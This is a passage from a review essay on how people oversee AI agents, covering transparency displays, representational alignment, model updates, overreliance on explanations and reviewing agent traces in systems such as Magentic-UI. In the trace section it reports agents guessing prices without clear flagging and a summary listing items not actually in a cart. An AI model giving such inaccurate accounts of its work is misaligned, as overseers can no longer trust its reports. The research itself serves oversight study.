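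In their main example, a user asks for the average mission length in a table of astronauts, and the model writes code that divides each astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS" appears in the list of missions. That works for Space Shuttle flights, whose names begin with STS, but not for Apollo 11. The tool shows the user two steps instead of the code. The second is "column 'Space Flight (hr)' divided by count 'STS' from column 'Missions'". The user can see the faulty count, replace it with the number of commas plus one, and run the calculation again.

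Fixed rules rather than a model generate these steps from the code, so the steps describe what the program does. But they also have to work as instructions. When Liu and colleagues fed them back unchanged, the newly generated code gave the same output about 85% of the time, so a user who resubmitted a correct description could still get a different result.

The two roles also call for different words. "String" is a precise instruction to a code-writing model but means little to most spreadsheet users, so the designers chose "text". Python counts positions in a list from zero, so they had to add one to each position before displaying it and subtract one before sending it back.

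Liu and colleagues compared this tool with one in which users broke down the problem themselves and specified the type of answer they wanted. Twelve people used each version, and all 24 completed their three tasks. The group with translated steps averaged 32 minutes 38 seconds and the other group averaged 27 minutes 51 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant. The number of queries, reported workload and usability ratings did not differ significantly either.

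The groups did differ in how they recovered from errors. People with translated steps were more likely to recognise a partly correct answer and build on it. They moved on to the next step 19 times, compared with 7 for the other group. In the two harder tasks they started over 3 times, compared with 10 for the other group. One participant, asked to find how often New Orleans had won the Super Bowl, saw in the steps that the tool had counted games held in the city and redirected it to the column of winners.

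In interviews, participants said the steps increased their confidence, but the study did not measure whether that confidence was justified. The tables had only 20 to 30 rows, so people in either group could check many answers by eye. The steps might matter more in a table with 20,000 rows, which nobody can check that way. Several participants expected this, but the experiment did not test it.

### A shared graph for lesson plans

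CoMAP tries to centre the work on a shared artefact, the project plan. The plan has six kinds of card (learners, objectives, strategies, activities, resources and assessments), and labelled arrows show how they depend on one another. Teachers interviewed before the design had complained that these elements were scattered across a document and that they had to scroll back and forth to track the links. A graph should have better cognitive fit than an ordinary, sequential lesson plan for questions about a network of links, such as "which activities serve this objective?"

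The agent in the chat panel receives the whole graph as text and proposes new or changed cards, which appear on the canvas once the teacher accepts them. The teacher can also click a card and ask the AI to improve it or split it into smaller parts. The program then shows the old and new versions side by side. Because every change updates the same graph, the agent's next suggestion takes the teacher's edits into account.

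Li and Jiang asked 30 educators to plan one project with CoMAP and another with a chat assistant and a separate document. Half started with each arrangement, and both arrangements used GPT-4.1. After each task, they presented their plans to a partner. Participants rated their ability to express their own design at 6.13 with CoMAP and 4.15 with chat, apparently on a seven-point scale. They rated their understanding of their partner's design at 5.77 and 4.29. CoMAP also scored higher on transparency (5.42 against 4.45) and controllability (5.02 against 4.16). Participants accepted 76% of the AI's suggestions and modified 40%.

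These differences are sizeable, but they are in how people felt about their work. The measures did not include independent grading of the plans, and session length did not differ significantly. Participants using CoMAP sent fewer chat messages, 11.8 on average compared with 18.6, but they also had buttons for requests that the other group had to type.

The comparison also changed several things. CoMAP users had a graph, ready-made examples, AI tools attached to each card and previews of changes. Li and Jiang acknowledge that they cannot attribute the benefits to any one component. A fairer test of the graph would give both groups the same AI tools and previews, but show one group the plan as a graph and the other an outline.

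In both the spreadsheet tool and CoMAP, the person and the model work in different formats. The spreadsheet user reads English while the computer runs Python, and the teacher sees cards while the agent reads and writes structured text. These designs suggest that a reliable translation can serve the same purpose as the common text stream that De Masi considers the terminal's great advantage. The designer then has to check the translation as well as the agent. If CoMAP drew an arrow between the wrong cards, a teacher who looked only at the canvas could not tell whether the agent or the display had made the mistake.

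### Measuring whether concepts match

Representational alignment concerns internal representations, which are less visible than a document. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to anything that processes information, so it can describe two people, a person and a monkey, or a person and a model. Researchers cannot inspect a person's concepts directly, and companies often keep the internals of their models private. Researchers therefore often ask the person and the model to judge how similar things are, then compare the answers.

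Suppose an email assistant and its user each rate how similar archiving, deleting, labelling and flagging a message are, scoring each of the six pairs from 0 to 100. The user sees deleting as unlike the other three because it can lose the message. The assistant groups archiving with deleting because both clear a message from the inbox.

| Pair | User's rating | Model's rating | User's rank | Model's rank |
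|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and flag | 90 | 95 | 1 | 1 |
| Archive and label | 70 | 50 | 2 | 3 |
| Archive and flag | 60 | 40 | 3 | 4 |
| Archive and delete | 30 | 80 | 4 | 2 |
| Delete and label | 10 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Delete and flag | 5 | 15 | 6 | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orderings. With no ties, it is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. The squared differences are 0, 1, 1, 4, 0 and 0, which add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/210, or about 0.83. A value of 1 would mean identical orderings, and 0 would mean no relationship.

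Pearson's correlation, which takes account of the size of the ratings as well as their order, is 0.70 for the same ratings. A third method uses the ratings to answer triplet questions, such as "is archiving more like deleting or more like labelling?" Four items yield 12 such questions, and the user and the model agree on 10 of them.

A reassuring score of 0.83 can hide the disagreement most likely to cause harm. If the user says "get these out of my inbox", the model may treat deletion as a reasonable substitute for archiving. Because the score is an average over pairs, this confusion counts no more than a disagreement about labels and flags. A designer would learn more from the individual pairs, especially those that match a reversible action with an irreversible one.

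In *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024) used this procedure on 67 everyday objects, which make 2,211 pairs. They took ratings from eight people in an earlier study and asked language models to rate the same words. Each model answered as 24 simulated participants, with names such as "Dr. Garcia". Of the models tested, GPT-4o came closest to the human average, but none reproduced the variation between people, and all matched individuals only moderately. Changes to the prompt and settings also affected the scores.

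The difference between group and individual matters for agents because an agent usually works for one person at a time. A model that matches the average view of which messages are urgent could still be wrong about what its user considers urgent.

### Does similarity help people and agents work together?

There is a good theoretical reason to expect some benefit. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, imagine a teacher who sees a new object and a student who does not. The teacher can describe it only by answering triplet questions, such as whether it is more like a cat than a dog. If the student's concepts would reverse a share ε of those answers, the teacher is in effect communicating over a noisy channel, and the number of answers needed grows by a factor of at least 1/(1 − H(ε)), where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1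 − ε).

With 10% of answers reversed, the teacher needs about 1.9 times as many answers. With 25% reversed, the factor is 5.3, and at 50% the answers carry no information. Above 50% the factor falls again, because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can flip them back. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship, with very similar and very dissimilar partners learning faster than those in the middle.

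Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured how closely 491 image-recognition models aligned with human similarity judgments, using more than 425,000 judgments from 1,200 people. Models with high or low alignment learned new image categories from a few examples better than models with medium alignment, even after accounting for their accuracy on the original training task. The highly aligned models also performed better on misleading photographs and sketches of familiar objects.

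This evidence shows how well models learn, not whether people work better with them. Ogg and colleagues also did not have people and models work together on a task. Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that higher representational alignment does not always lead to better performance or more humanlike behaviour. They cite research in which better-performing object-recognition models often matched human judgments less well. A direct test would compare two equally accurate agents, one with representations more similar to its users' than the other's, and measure how quickly people could instruct each agent and how many of its errors they caught.

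*Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) sets out three requirements for a "thought partner", a system that thinks with a person and is more than a tool for thinking. The system should understand the person's goals, beliefs and limitations, the person should be able to understand the system, and both should understand the world well enough to have common ground, including a shared representation of the task. Collins and colleagues propose building in these abilities explicitly, with models of the human partner and the task, and do not expect them to emerge dependably from training on more data. They present a research programme, not an experimental result.

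Their account also leaves room for people and agents to differ. They want thought partners to complement people's limitations, and they list diversity of opinion, along with forming common ground, among the challenges of deliberating together. Differences can help expose mistakes. Suppose a person and an agent each sort 100 messages into "keep" and "discard", and each gets 20 wrong. If they make the same 20 mistakes, comparing their answers reveals none of them. If their mistakes are independent, they will both be wrong on only about 4 messages and will disagree on about 32, which someone should then check again.

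The low end of the U-shaped curve does not support this argument, because in the theory a very dissimilar partner is useful when its answers are predictably reversed, whereas a second opinion is useful because its errors are unrelated to one's own. Independence also has a drawback, since somebody has to settle the 32 disagreements. If the agent's reasons make no sense to the person, they may give way in cases where they were right.

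So people probably need to share some concepts with an agent but not others. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) requires people and AI agents to have "appropriate and mutually compatible representations", which need not be identical. It also requires at least one responsible person to have a proper technical and moral understanding of the system. One of its scenarios is a hiring program that infers traits such as creativity from applicants' facial expressions, words and tone of voice. The employer receives a list of those who passed but no explanation of the scores. The program might detect things that an interviewer would miss, but the employer can't tell a useful difference in judgment from a prejudice. Similarly, the email assistant may classify messages in ways its user would never think of, as long as both distinguish archiving from deleting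 in the same way.

### When an update changes the agent

People learn where an agent is reliable and adjust their checking accordingly. An update to the agent can make this knowledge wrong. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score to measure how much of it still holds after an update. The score is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right.

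Imagine an agent that categorises 100 expense claims. Its old model gets 80 right and makes all 20 of its mistakes on claims in foreign currencies. The person in charge knows this, checks every foreign claim and corrects the errors, so the final result is perfect. A new model gets all the foreign claims right but makes 10 mistakes on domestic ones, which raises the agent's accuracy from 80% to 90%. The person still checks only the foreign claims, so the final result now contains 10 errors. Of the 80 claims that the old model got right, the new one gets 70 right, which gives a compatibility score of 70/80, or 0.875.

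Bansal and colleagues found in experiments with people that an update which improves a model's accuracy can make the human-AI team perform worse. They proposed adding a penalty during training for errors the previous model did not make. This penalty can reduce accuracy, so developers have to decide how much improvement to give up for consistency.

Their score is harder to apply to agents because it needs cases with a single right answer, while an agent can reach the same result by many routes. After an update, a coding agent might pass as many tests as before but start editing files it had previously left alone. Users would have to change how they expect it to behave, but a score based on outcomes would not reflect the change.

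The ways people give instructions can also go out of date. Liu and colleagues found that seeing the translated steps just once could change how a person worded later requests. Participants picked up phrases such as "create a column" and "select rows where" because they worked. Liu and colleagues expect different products to teach people different "dialects". If an update changes which phrases work, experienced users' habits could stop helping them, even if newcomers find the new version easier.

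## What a system should disclose: intentions, reasons, forecasts and uncertainty

Users cannot predict from experience what an agent will do if it is unfamiliar or an update has changed it, so they have to judge each job by what the interface discloses. A designer could disclose anything from a one-line plan to every step of the agent's reasoning. In experiments on this choice over more than a decade, some kinds of information helped people reject bad proposals, while others made no difference or led people to miss mistakes.

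### Three levels of disclosure

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a scheme for military robots and software agents. They built it on situation awareness, a term for how well a person knows the state of a changing environment. Mica Endsley's theory divides this knowledge into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Chen and colleagues set out what an interface should show about an agent to support each of these:

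- **Level 1:** the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- **Level 2:** its reasons, and the constraints it took into account.
- **Level 3:** its forecasts, including the likely consequences, the chance of success and how uncertain the forecasts are.

Suppose a user in Leeds asks an agent to book a train that reaches London by 2 p.m. on Thursday and costs no more than £80. Before buying anything, the agent could display the following.

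| Kind of information | Display |
|---|---|
| Level 1: state and intentions | Search finished, nothing bought yet. Next step: buy a non-refundable ticket for Thursday's 10:15, £62. |
| Level 2: reasons | Cheapest direct train that arrives before 14:00. The 11:15 costs £86, which is over the limit. Routes with a change excluded. |
| Level 3: forecasts and uncertainty | Expected arrival 12:30, with a 3% chance of arriving after 14:00. Engineering works not checked. |
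| Beliefs about the user | Starts from Leeds, wants a direct train, has no railcard. |

Each row can expose a different mistake. If the meeting has moved to Friday, the user can see the problem at level 1. A user willing to change trains to leave later needs level 2 to learn that the agent ruled this out. Level 3 shows that the agent hasn't checked for engineering works, and the last row lets a user with a railcard point out that the fare is too high.

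The last row reflects Joseph Lyons's Human-Robot Transparency model of 2013. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes the model as covering both what the machine tells the person and how well the machine understands the person. If the interface displays that understanding, the person can correct it. Lyons also wanted systems to show how they divide the work with the user. For example, the train agent might leave the user to cancel an earlier booking, and the user needs to know that.

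Chen and colleagues do not think every display needs all three levels. Someone with little time may need only the proposed action and its likely result. They also do not expect transparency to increase trust, because a display that shows an agent is unreliable should reduce it. Their aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

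### What happened when researchers added levels

The best-known test is by Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. College students directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through simulated missions. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Every participant completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels. In each set, the agent was wrong three times because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

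Participants performed better as the researchers added levels of disclosure. With all three levels, they were best at following the agent when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong. Trust and perceived usability also rose, but workload and response time did not. Disclosure probably worked so well here partly because of the source of the agent's errors. A participant who knew the commander's intent could compare it with the agent's reasons and notice what the agent had left out.

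Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a slightly different interface and added uncertainty separately, as the last step. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) reports that performance was again best with the fullest display and workload did not rise, but people took longer to respond.

In another experiment in the same review, people watched for threats while keeping track of a small robot that carried a squad's supplies. They understood the robot's reasons and predicted its next state better when its display included forecasts. Adding coloured borders to show the robot's uncertainty about what it had detected brought no further benefit.

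Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for all such experiments in safety-critical work up to January 2021 and found 17. They saw a general trend towards better performance, and only two experiments reported higher workload. The benefits were clearest when people judged an agent's proposals or supervised it and could step in. The effects were unclear when people only monitored the agent, and most of these studies did not measure performance because the participants had nothing to do but watch. This is a significant gap in the evidence on AI agents, because someone who lets an agent work through a long task is mostly watching.

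The review has other limitations. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. All of them added information cumulatively, so they cannot show whether forecasts alone would have worked as well as all three levels. Reporting was too uneven for van de Merwe and colleagues to pool the results statistically. Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, a project that led to a 2023 doctoral thesis, but could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Ten studies are too few to rule out a benefit, but designers should not assume that transparency will improve performance in a new product.

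Studies of professional operators have also produced mixed results. Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed crews in a nuclear power plant simulator (*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*). In the first two, the displays showed what automatic controllers were doing to individual components. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that crews responded faster, detected more problems and found the work less complex.

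In the third experiment, an agent-like system ran plant procedures, and separate screens showed its current and past activities. Crews gained nothing from these screens and became worse at detecting deviations in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews struggled to watch the agent and the plant at once, and that the separate screens drew their attention away. This system is the closest of the three to a present-day AI agent, and the result supports De Masi's preference for placing an explanation beside the action it explains.

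### More information, more work?

Extra information takes time to read, but it can also save the person from having to work something out. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, cite studies in which transparency lowered workload, studies in which it raised workload and studies in which it had little effect. They propose a way to calculate how much detail an explanation should keep. It selects the explanation Z that maximises

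I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z).

X is the full set of features the agent considers, and Y is the value it assigns to an option. I(Y;Z) measures how much information the explanation Z gives about that value, and I(X;Z) measures how much detail about the features it contains. β sets the penalty for detail. For the train agent, raising β might reduce the explanation from a list of every fare to two groups, "within budget" and "too expensive".

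In experiments with two simple tasks, Sanneman and colleagues found that people reported higher workload with more complex explanations, and understood the agent's values less well when an explanation lost more information about them. Designers can therefore use the method to adjust explanations to the time and attention a user can spare. But it needs a numerical description of the agent's values, which is easier to obtain for a robot on a grid than for an agent that runs on a language model.

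Too little information can also be tiring. In *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021), 18 students worked in pairs to move objects with nine real robots, which they controlled from tablets. Participants reported the most effort and frustration when the tablet gave no feedback. They reported the least effort when status information appeared both on the robots and at the edges of the screen, but the least frustration when it appeared only at the edges.

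Another option is to let people choose which information to see. Mor Vered and colleagues, in a paper for OZCHI's 2018 workshop *Interaction Design for Explainable AI*, gave 36 students a task like Mercado's. An agent proposed two plans, and the student had to pick the better one or reject both. In one version, students had to go through the agent's inputs, inferences and forecasts in a fixed order. In the other, they opened whichever tabs they wanted.

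Students who chose for themselves scored 55.0% and the others 50.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who chose also took about 15% less time and reported more trust in the agent. Vered and colleagues conclude that choice reduced workload without reducing performance, but they report response times rather than a workload scale. The extra trust is also hard to count as a benefit, because students in both versions were wrong almost half the time.

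Information on demand suits people who know what to look for. In the train example, a user who doesn't suspect a problem with engineering works has no reason to open the forecast. A fixed sequence at least ensures that everyone sees the warning. A designer could combine the two by always showing the warnings that might change the decision and leaving the rest for the user to open.

### Whether to show confidence

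Two recent experiments found no benefit from showing confidence ratings to help people decide when to check a system's advice. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, used a simplified ship-navigation task in which an imperfect aid advised people on avoiding collisions. People followed the aid's advice more often and performed better when the instructions explained which features of the situation it considered, but showing a confidence estimate beside each recommendation did not improve their performance.

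*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a similar contrast. Greater transparency made people faster and more accurate, lowered their workload and raised their trust, but labelling the advice "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not improve accuracy. The transparency result is particularly useful because people became better at telling good advice from bad, whereas Pharmer and colleagues' participants might have improved just by following a mostly reliable aid more often.

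Uncertainty displays can also be unpopular even when they help. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that, in a test of an interface for managing unmanned vehicles, operators performed better when the display showed uncertainty, but usability appeared to fall. Naming a specific gap, such as "engineering works not checked", may be more useful than "80% confident" because it tells the user what to check. The experiments did not compare these two forms.

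Trust ratings are a poor way to choose between such displays. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), an experiment with roughly 190 people, participants with the more transparent display took 13.5 seconds on average to make correct decisions, compared with 18.0 for the others, and reported slightly lower workload. Their trust depended on how reliable the advice was and did not differ between the displays. This is what Chen and colleagues had hoped for, but a designer looking only at trust scores would have concluded that transparency made no difference.

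### Explanations that make mistakes harder to catch

An accurate reason can still distract, as Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) showed in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*. They studied RoboLeader, a software agent that proposed route changes for a convoy of robotic vehicles. Some participants saw only the proposed change. Others also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third group saw the reason and the age of the information, such as one hour.

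In the first of two experiments, participants knew little about the alternative route. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that the reason alone improved route choices and made people less likely to go along with the agent uncritically. When the display also showed the age of the information, people did about as badly as those who saw no reason, yet trusted the agent more than those who saw the reason alone. The likely problem is that "one hour" is ambiguous, since fog reported an hour ago may have cleared or thickened and the display gave people no way to find out.

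In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. Reasons did little to help anyone, and they worsened the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. An explanation is less useful to someone who already has the facts needed to judge the proposal.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a related problem, found in experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Everyone received equally good predictions, but only some could see how the model calculated them. Some models used a few features of each apartment, and others used many.

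People who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely. Seeing a model's workings also made people worse at correcting its large mistakes, such as overpricing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra detail overloaded people. The apartment's unusual combination of rooms was the sign of a mistake, and people studying the formula may have paid less attention to it. In Mercado's missions, by contrast, the agent's reasons helped people find the error because they could compare those reasons with facts the agent had missed.

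Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help people when the AI advising them is about as accurate as they are. Participants either classified beer and book reviews as positive or negative, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. The AI's advice helped them, but adding explanations did not help further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

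Average accuracy can conceal this effect. An agent might make 100 proposals, of which 80 are good. If explanations raise a user's acceptance rate from 80% to 90% for good and bad proposals alike, the user accepts 8 more good proposals and 2 more bad ones. The user makes more correct decisions overall but is no better at telling good proposals from bad ones. If the two extra mistakes are non-refundable tickets for the wrong day, the user may be worse off.

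### Asking people to think first

One proposed remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people choosing ingredient substitutions to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some participants had to decide first and could then revise their choice. Others had to wait for the advice or click to request it. Taken together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice compared with ordinary explanations but did not eliminate it.

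But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the benefits went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Deciding before seeing the system's answer could take even more time with agents. A traveller who must choose a train before seeing the agent's choice has already done most of the job, and a programmer cannot draft forty edits in advance to compare with the agent's. Deciding first makes more sense for a few consequential judgments, such as which customers should receive a refund.

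Making the advice easier to check may be less burdensome. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which a total of 731 people were asked to find the exits of mazes with a simulated AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. By this reasoning, the train agent should link to the timetable and fare it used. A fluent paragraph about balancing cost and convenience would add reading without helping the traveller verify the advice.

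### What changes with language models

Most of these experiments used simulated agents with prepared displays, or models that performed one narrow task. A language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. The explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, a problem discussed in a later section. Even if it does, there is still the older problem of people accepting answers whether or not they are correct.

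*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people who answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, as they had in Bansal's study. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The finding about sources fits the maze experiments, because sources give the reader something outside the model to check. Contradictions can reveal a problem without any outside check, which is a reason to keep them when summarising an agent's work.

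Wording may also matter when a system expresses uncertainty. In an earlier experiment on medical questions with 404 people, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that answers beginning with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to agree with the system and more accurate overall. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. These results are more encouraging than those for confidence labels, but the tasks and displays differed too much between the studies to show that words work better than ratings.

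Both studies looked at answers to questions, which a person can check one at a time. An agent may make dozens of decisions before it reports, and a source for one fact is little help in judging whether the whole sequence made sense. The findings support linking to evidence and stating doubts specifically, but researchers still need to test both practices on longer agent tasks.

### Who needs which information

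The right level of detail also depends on the reader's job. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who had built systems in which several language-model agents work together. Eight had technical roles, such as software developer, and five had non-technical ones, such as product manager. They used "transparency" to mean quite different things:

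- **Reproducibility:** publishing code, models and settings so that others can obtain the same results.
- **Debugging:** seeing what each agent knew and did when something went wrong.
- **Boundary-setting:** telling users what the system cannot do. One participant remarked that products come with a list of abilities but very rarely with a list of things they can't do.
- **Visualization:** displaying how the agents communicate, for example as a group chat or a flow diagram.
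- **Auditing:** tracing how the system used data and arrived at an answer, especially in regulated work.

Naik and colleagues group these needs by audience: developers, users and the people responsible for governance. If the train agent books the wrong day, the traveller needs to know what it bought and whether they can get a refund. The agent's developer needs the exact date that one agent passed to another. An auditor at the traveller's company may want to know which personal data the system sent to the ticket seller.

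One display cannot serve the traveller, the developer and the auditor well, because the developer's record has too much detail for the traveller, and the traveller's summary leaves out what the auditor needs. Several participants wanted summaries for users and detailed traces for developers, which is sensible as long as the summary links to the full record. Reading such records after a run is a separate skill, covered in the next section.

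The interviews are better evidence about builders than about users. The participants used their own systems, but they all worked for one company and knew far more about AI than most travellers do. Their claims about non-technical users were mostly their own judgments of what such users need.

They also explained why disclosure often comes late. The "catch-22" of the title is that businesses need transparency to depend on a system for long, but at first they mainly want proof that it works. Another participant observed that developers tend to think about transparency only after something unexpected happens. That delay may be tolerable for explanations and diagrams, which a team can add later. But a developer who starts keeping records after the first wrong booking cannot use them to find out what caused it.

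## Reviewing the record of what an agent did

A complete record of an agent's work is useful only if people can find the mistakes in it, and for a long task, reading all of it may take longer than doing the job by hand. Designers therefore have to decide how much of a run to show and in what form. Most tests of these displays are small, but they suggest that people catch only the mistakes that look wrong.

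### What a trace contains

A trace is everything an interface shows about an agent's run. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent browses the web, runs code and handles files, has a trace with most of the usual parts. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes its layout. One side of the screen holds text: the user's task, the agent's plan, a description of each action, and a summary of each group of actions. The other side shows the browser live and stores screenshots taken at regular intervals. Clicking an icon beside an action brings up the matching screenshot. The trace ends with a final answer and a summary of the process. Users can also edit the plan and take over the browser, which a later section covers.

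Coding agents usually show a run as one long text log. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) introduces VibeTrace, which is built on the coding agent OpenCode and draws the run as a diagram instead. Each action is an icon whose size reflects how long the action took, and failed actions are red.

Some parts of a trace are better evidence than others. A screenshot records what the browser displayed, while a summary is the agent's own account. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin's sessions, a participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The text trace listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Yan and colleagues interviewed experienced users of coding agents, who also had doubts about summaries and preferred records of observable actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) examines what such summaries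 contain, which the next section covers.

Users may not know what kind of text they are reading. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), one participant mistook a page's accessibility tree for the agent's reasoning and then misdescribed what the agent had done. Seven participants lost track of whether the agent was running, had stopped or was waiting for them.

### Watching two panels at once

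Several products put the agent's text beside a live view of the page, so a person who reads the plan has to look away from the actions. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed 22 people recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, in this layout. Operator was working on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. Participants could pause a recording, or skip it if they disagreed with the agent.

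Eight participants described switching between the panels and often missing actions because the page changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess the agent's reasons because the interface showed only what the agent was doing. People also paid less attention to the rest of the page. One participant said of the products the agent had not chosen, "I did not even see other ones."

Supervision still seemed to help. People supervising Operator avoided the manipulation more often than people doing the tasks themselves on ten of the 16 websites, equally often on four and less often on two. Some of this improvement was due to Operator itself, which the researchers had picked because it avoided the most dark patterns in an earlier test.

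Tang and colleagues did not test a single-panel version, so they cannot show that the split screen caused the missed actions. A fast recording might be hard to follow in any layout. But the complaints fit the nuclear simulator experiment described earlier, in which crews got worse at detecting plant deviations when separate screens showed an agent's activities. Tang and colleagues recommend putting highlights and short explanations on the live page itself.

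Someone who sees every action still has to recognise which ones matter, and in a live view, a click that accepts a contract may look much like one that closes a menu. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected whether they corrected the ones they could see. Participants' comments suggested that they intervened when a risky moment seemed to need their judgment.

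### How much people read

Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's first study wanted to do something else while the agent ran and review the result later. They then faced a long, repetitive record of work they had not seen.

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed four software engineers during a short coding job, in which they used the coding agent Cline to write a script that copies data between Excel files. All four concentrated at the start, and three read the plan carefully, but attention later faded. When Cline began writing and running code, two looked away from the laptop, and another made the remark that became the paper's title. Afterwards they mostly checked whether the Excel file was right and paid little attention to the code that produced it.

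The researchers then questioned the engineers without letting them look back. None could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first function did. Forgetting the number of functions hardly matters. Checking the file instead of the code is a reasonable way to save effort, but one correct file does not show that the script will work on next month's data. Catalan and colleagues studied only four people on one task, so they could not estimate how common this behaviour is. They also did not test whether the engineers would miss a mistake. A later section describes *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which tested this with 36 programmers.

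Developers also seem to take such shortcuts in everyday work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they had difficulty reviewing code written by agents and sometimes treated test results as a guarantee that it was correct. In the login example, a developer doing this would accept the repair just because the tests passed.

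The basic conflict in trace design is between detail and readability. A mistake may lie in one action among dozens, so a trace detailed enough to expose it is tiring to read, while a short summary may leave that action out. For example, if an agent found the adult ticket price but estimated the child's, a person who reads only "found the ticket prices" won't know that one price was an estimate.

### Ten wrong answers about an aquarium

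Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied this conflict in three experiments with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI. They could watch, intervene and try again, so the researchers scored what the person and agent achieved together.

One task was to add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart, and one of nine completed attempts failed. Another was to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and five of ten failed, mostly because the agent had not scrolled down to the relevant recipes. The third was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong.

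The calculation is simple, four times the cost of one visit minus the cost of the passes, but the prices were hard to get right. In six attempts, the agent estimated the youth price because it could not find it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. If the estimate is $5 too low for one child, the calculated saving over four visits is $20 too low, an error that is hard to notice from the answer alone.

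The agent had also made two choices that the question left open:

- **Dates.** Daily tickets cost different amounts on different days. Three participants noticed this, and they wanted different remedies, such as using the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices.
- **Residency.** The agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

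When grading, the researchers accepted such default choices unless a participant had specified something else. The count of ten failures therefore understates how often the answer might have been wrong for a particular family.

The agent's assumption about residency seems to have come from the layout of each website. The aquarium's site requires visitors to tick a box to claim residency, and the agent consistently left it unticked. The Seattle Children's Museum lists all its prices on one page, and there the agent consistently assumed that the user was a resident. A parent would have no reason to expect this assumption to depend on how a website is laid out.

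Many participants looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed unlikely. This catches absurd results but not a plausible total based on a guessed price. Noticing a problem did not always help either. One participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was not using the official website.

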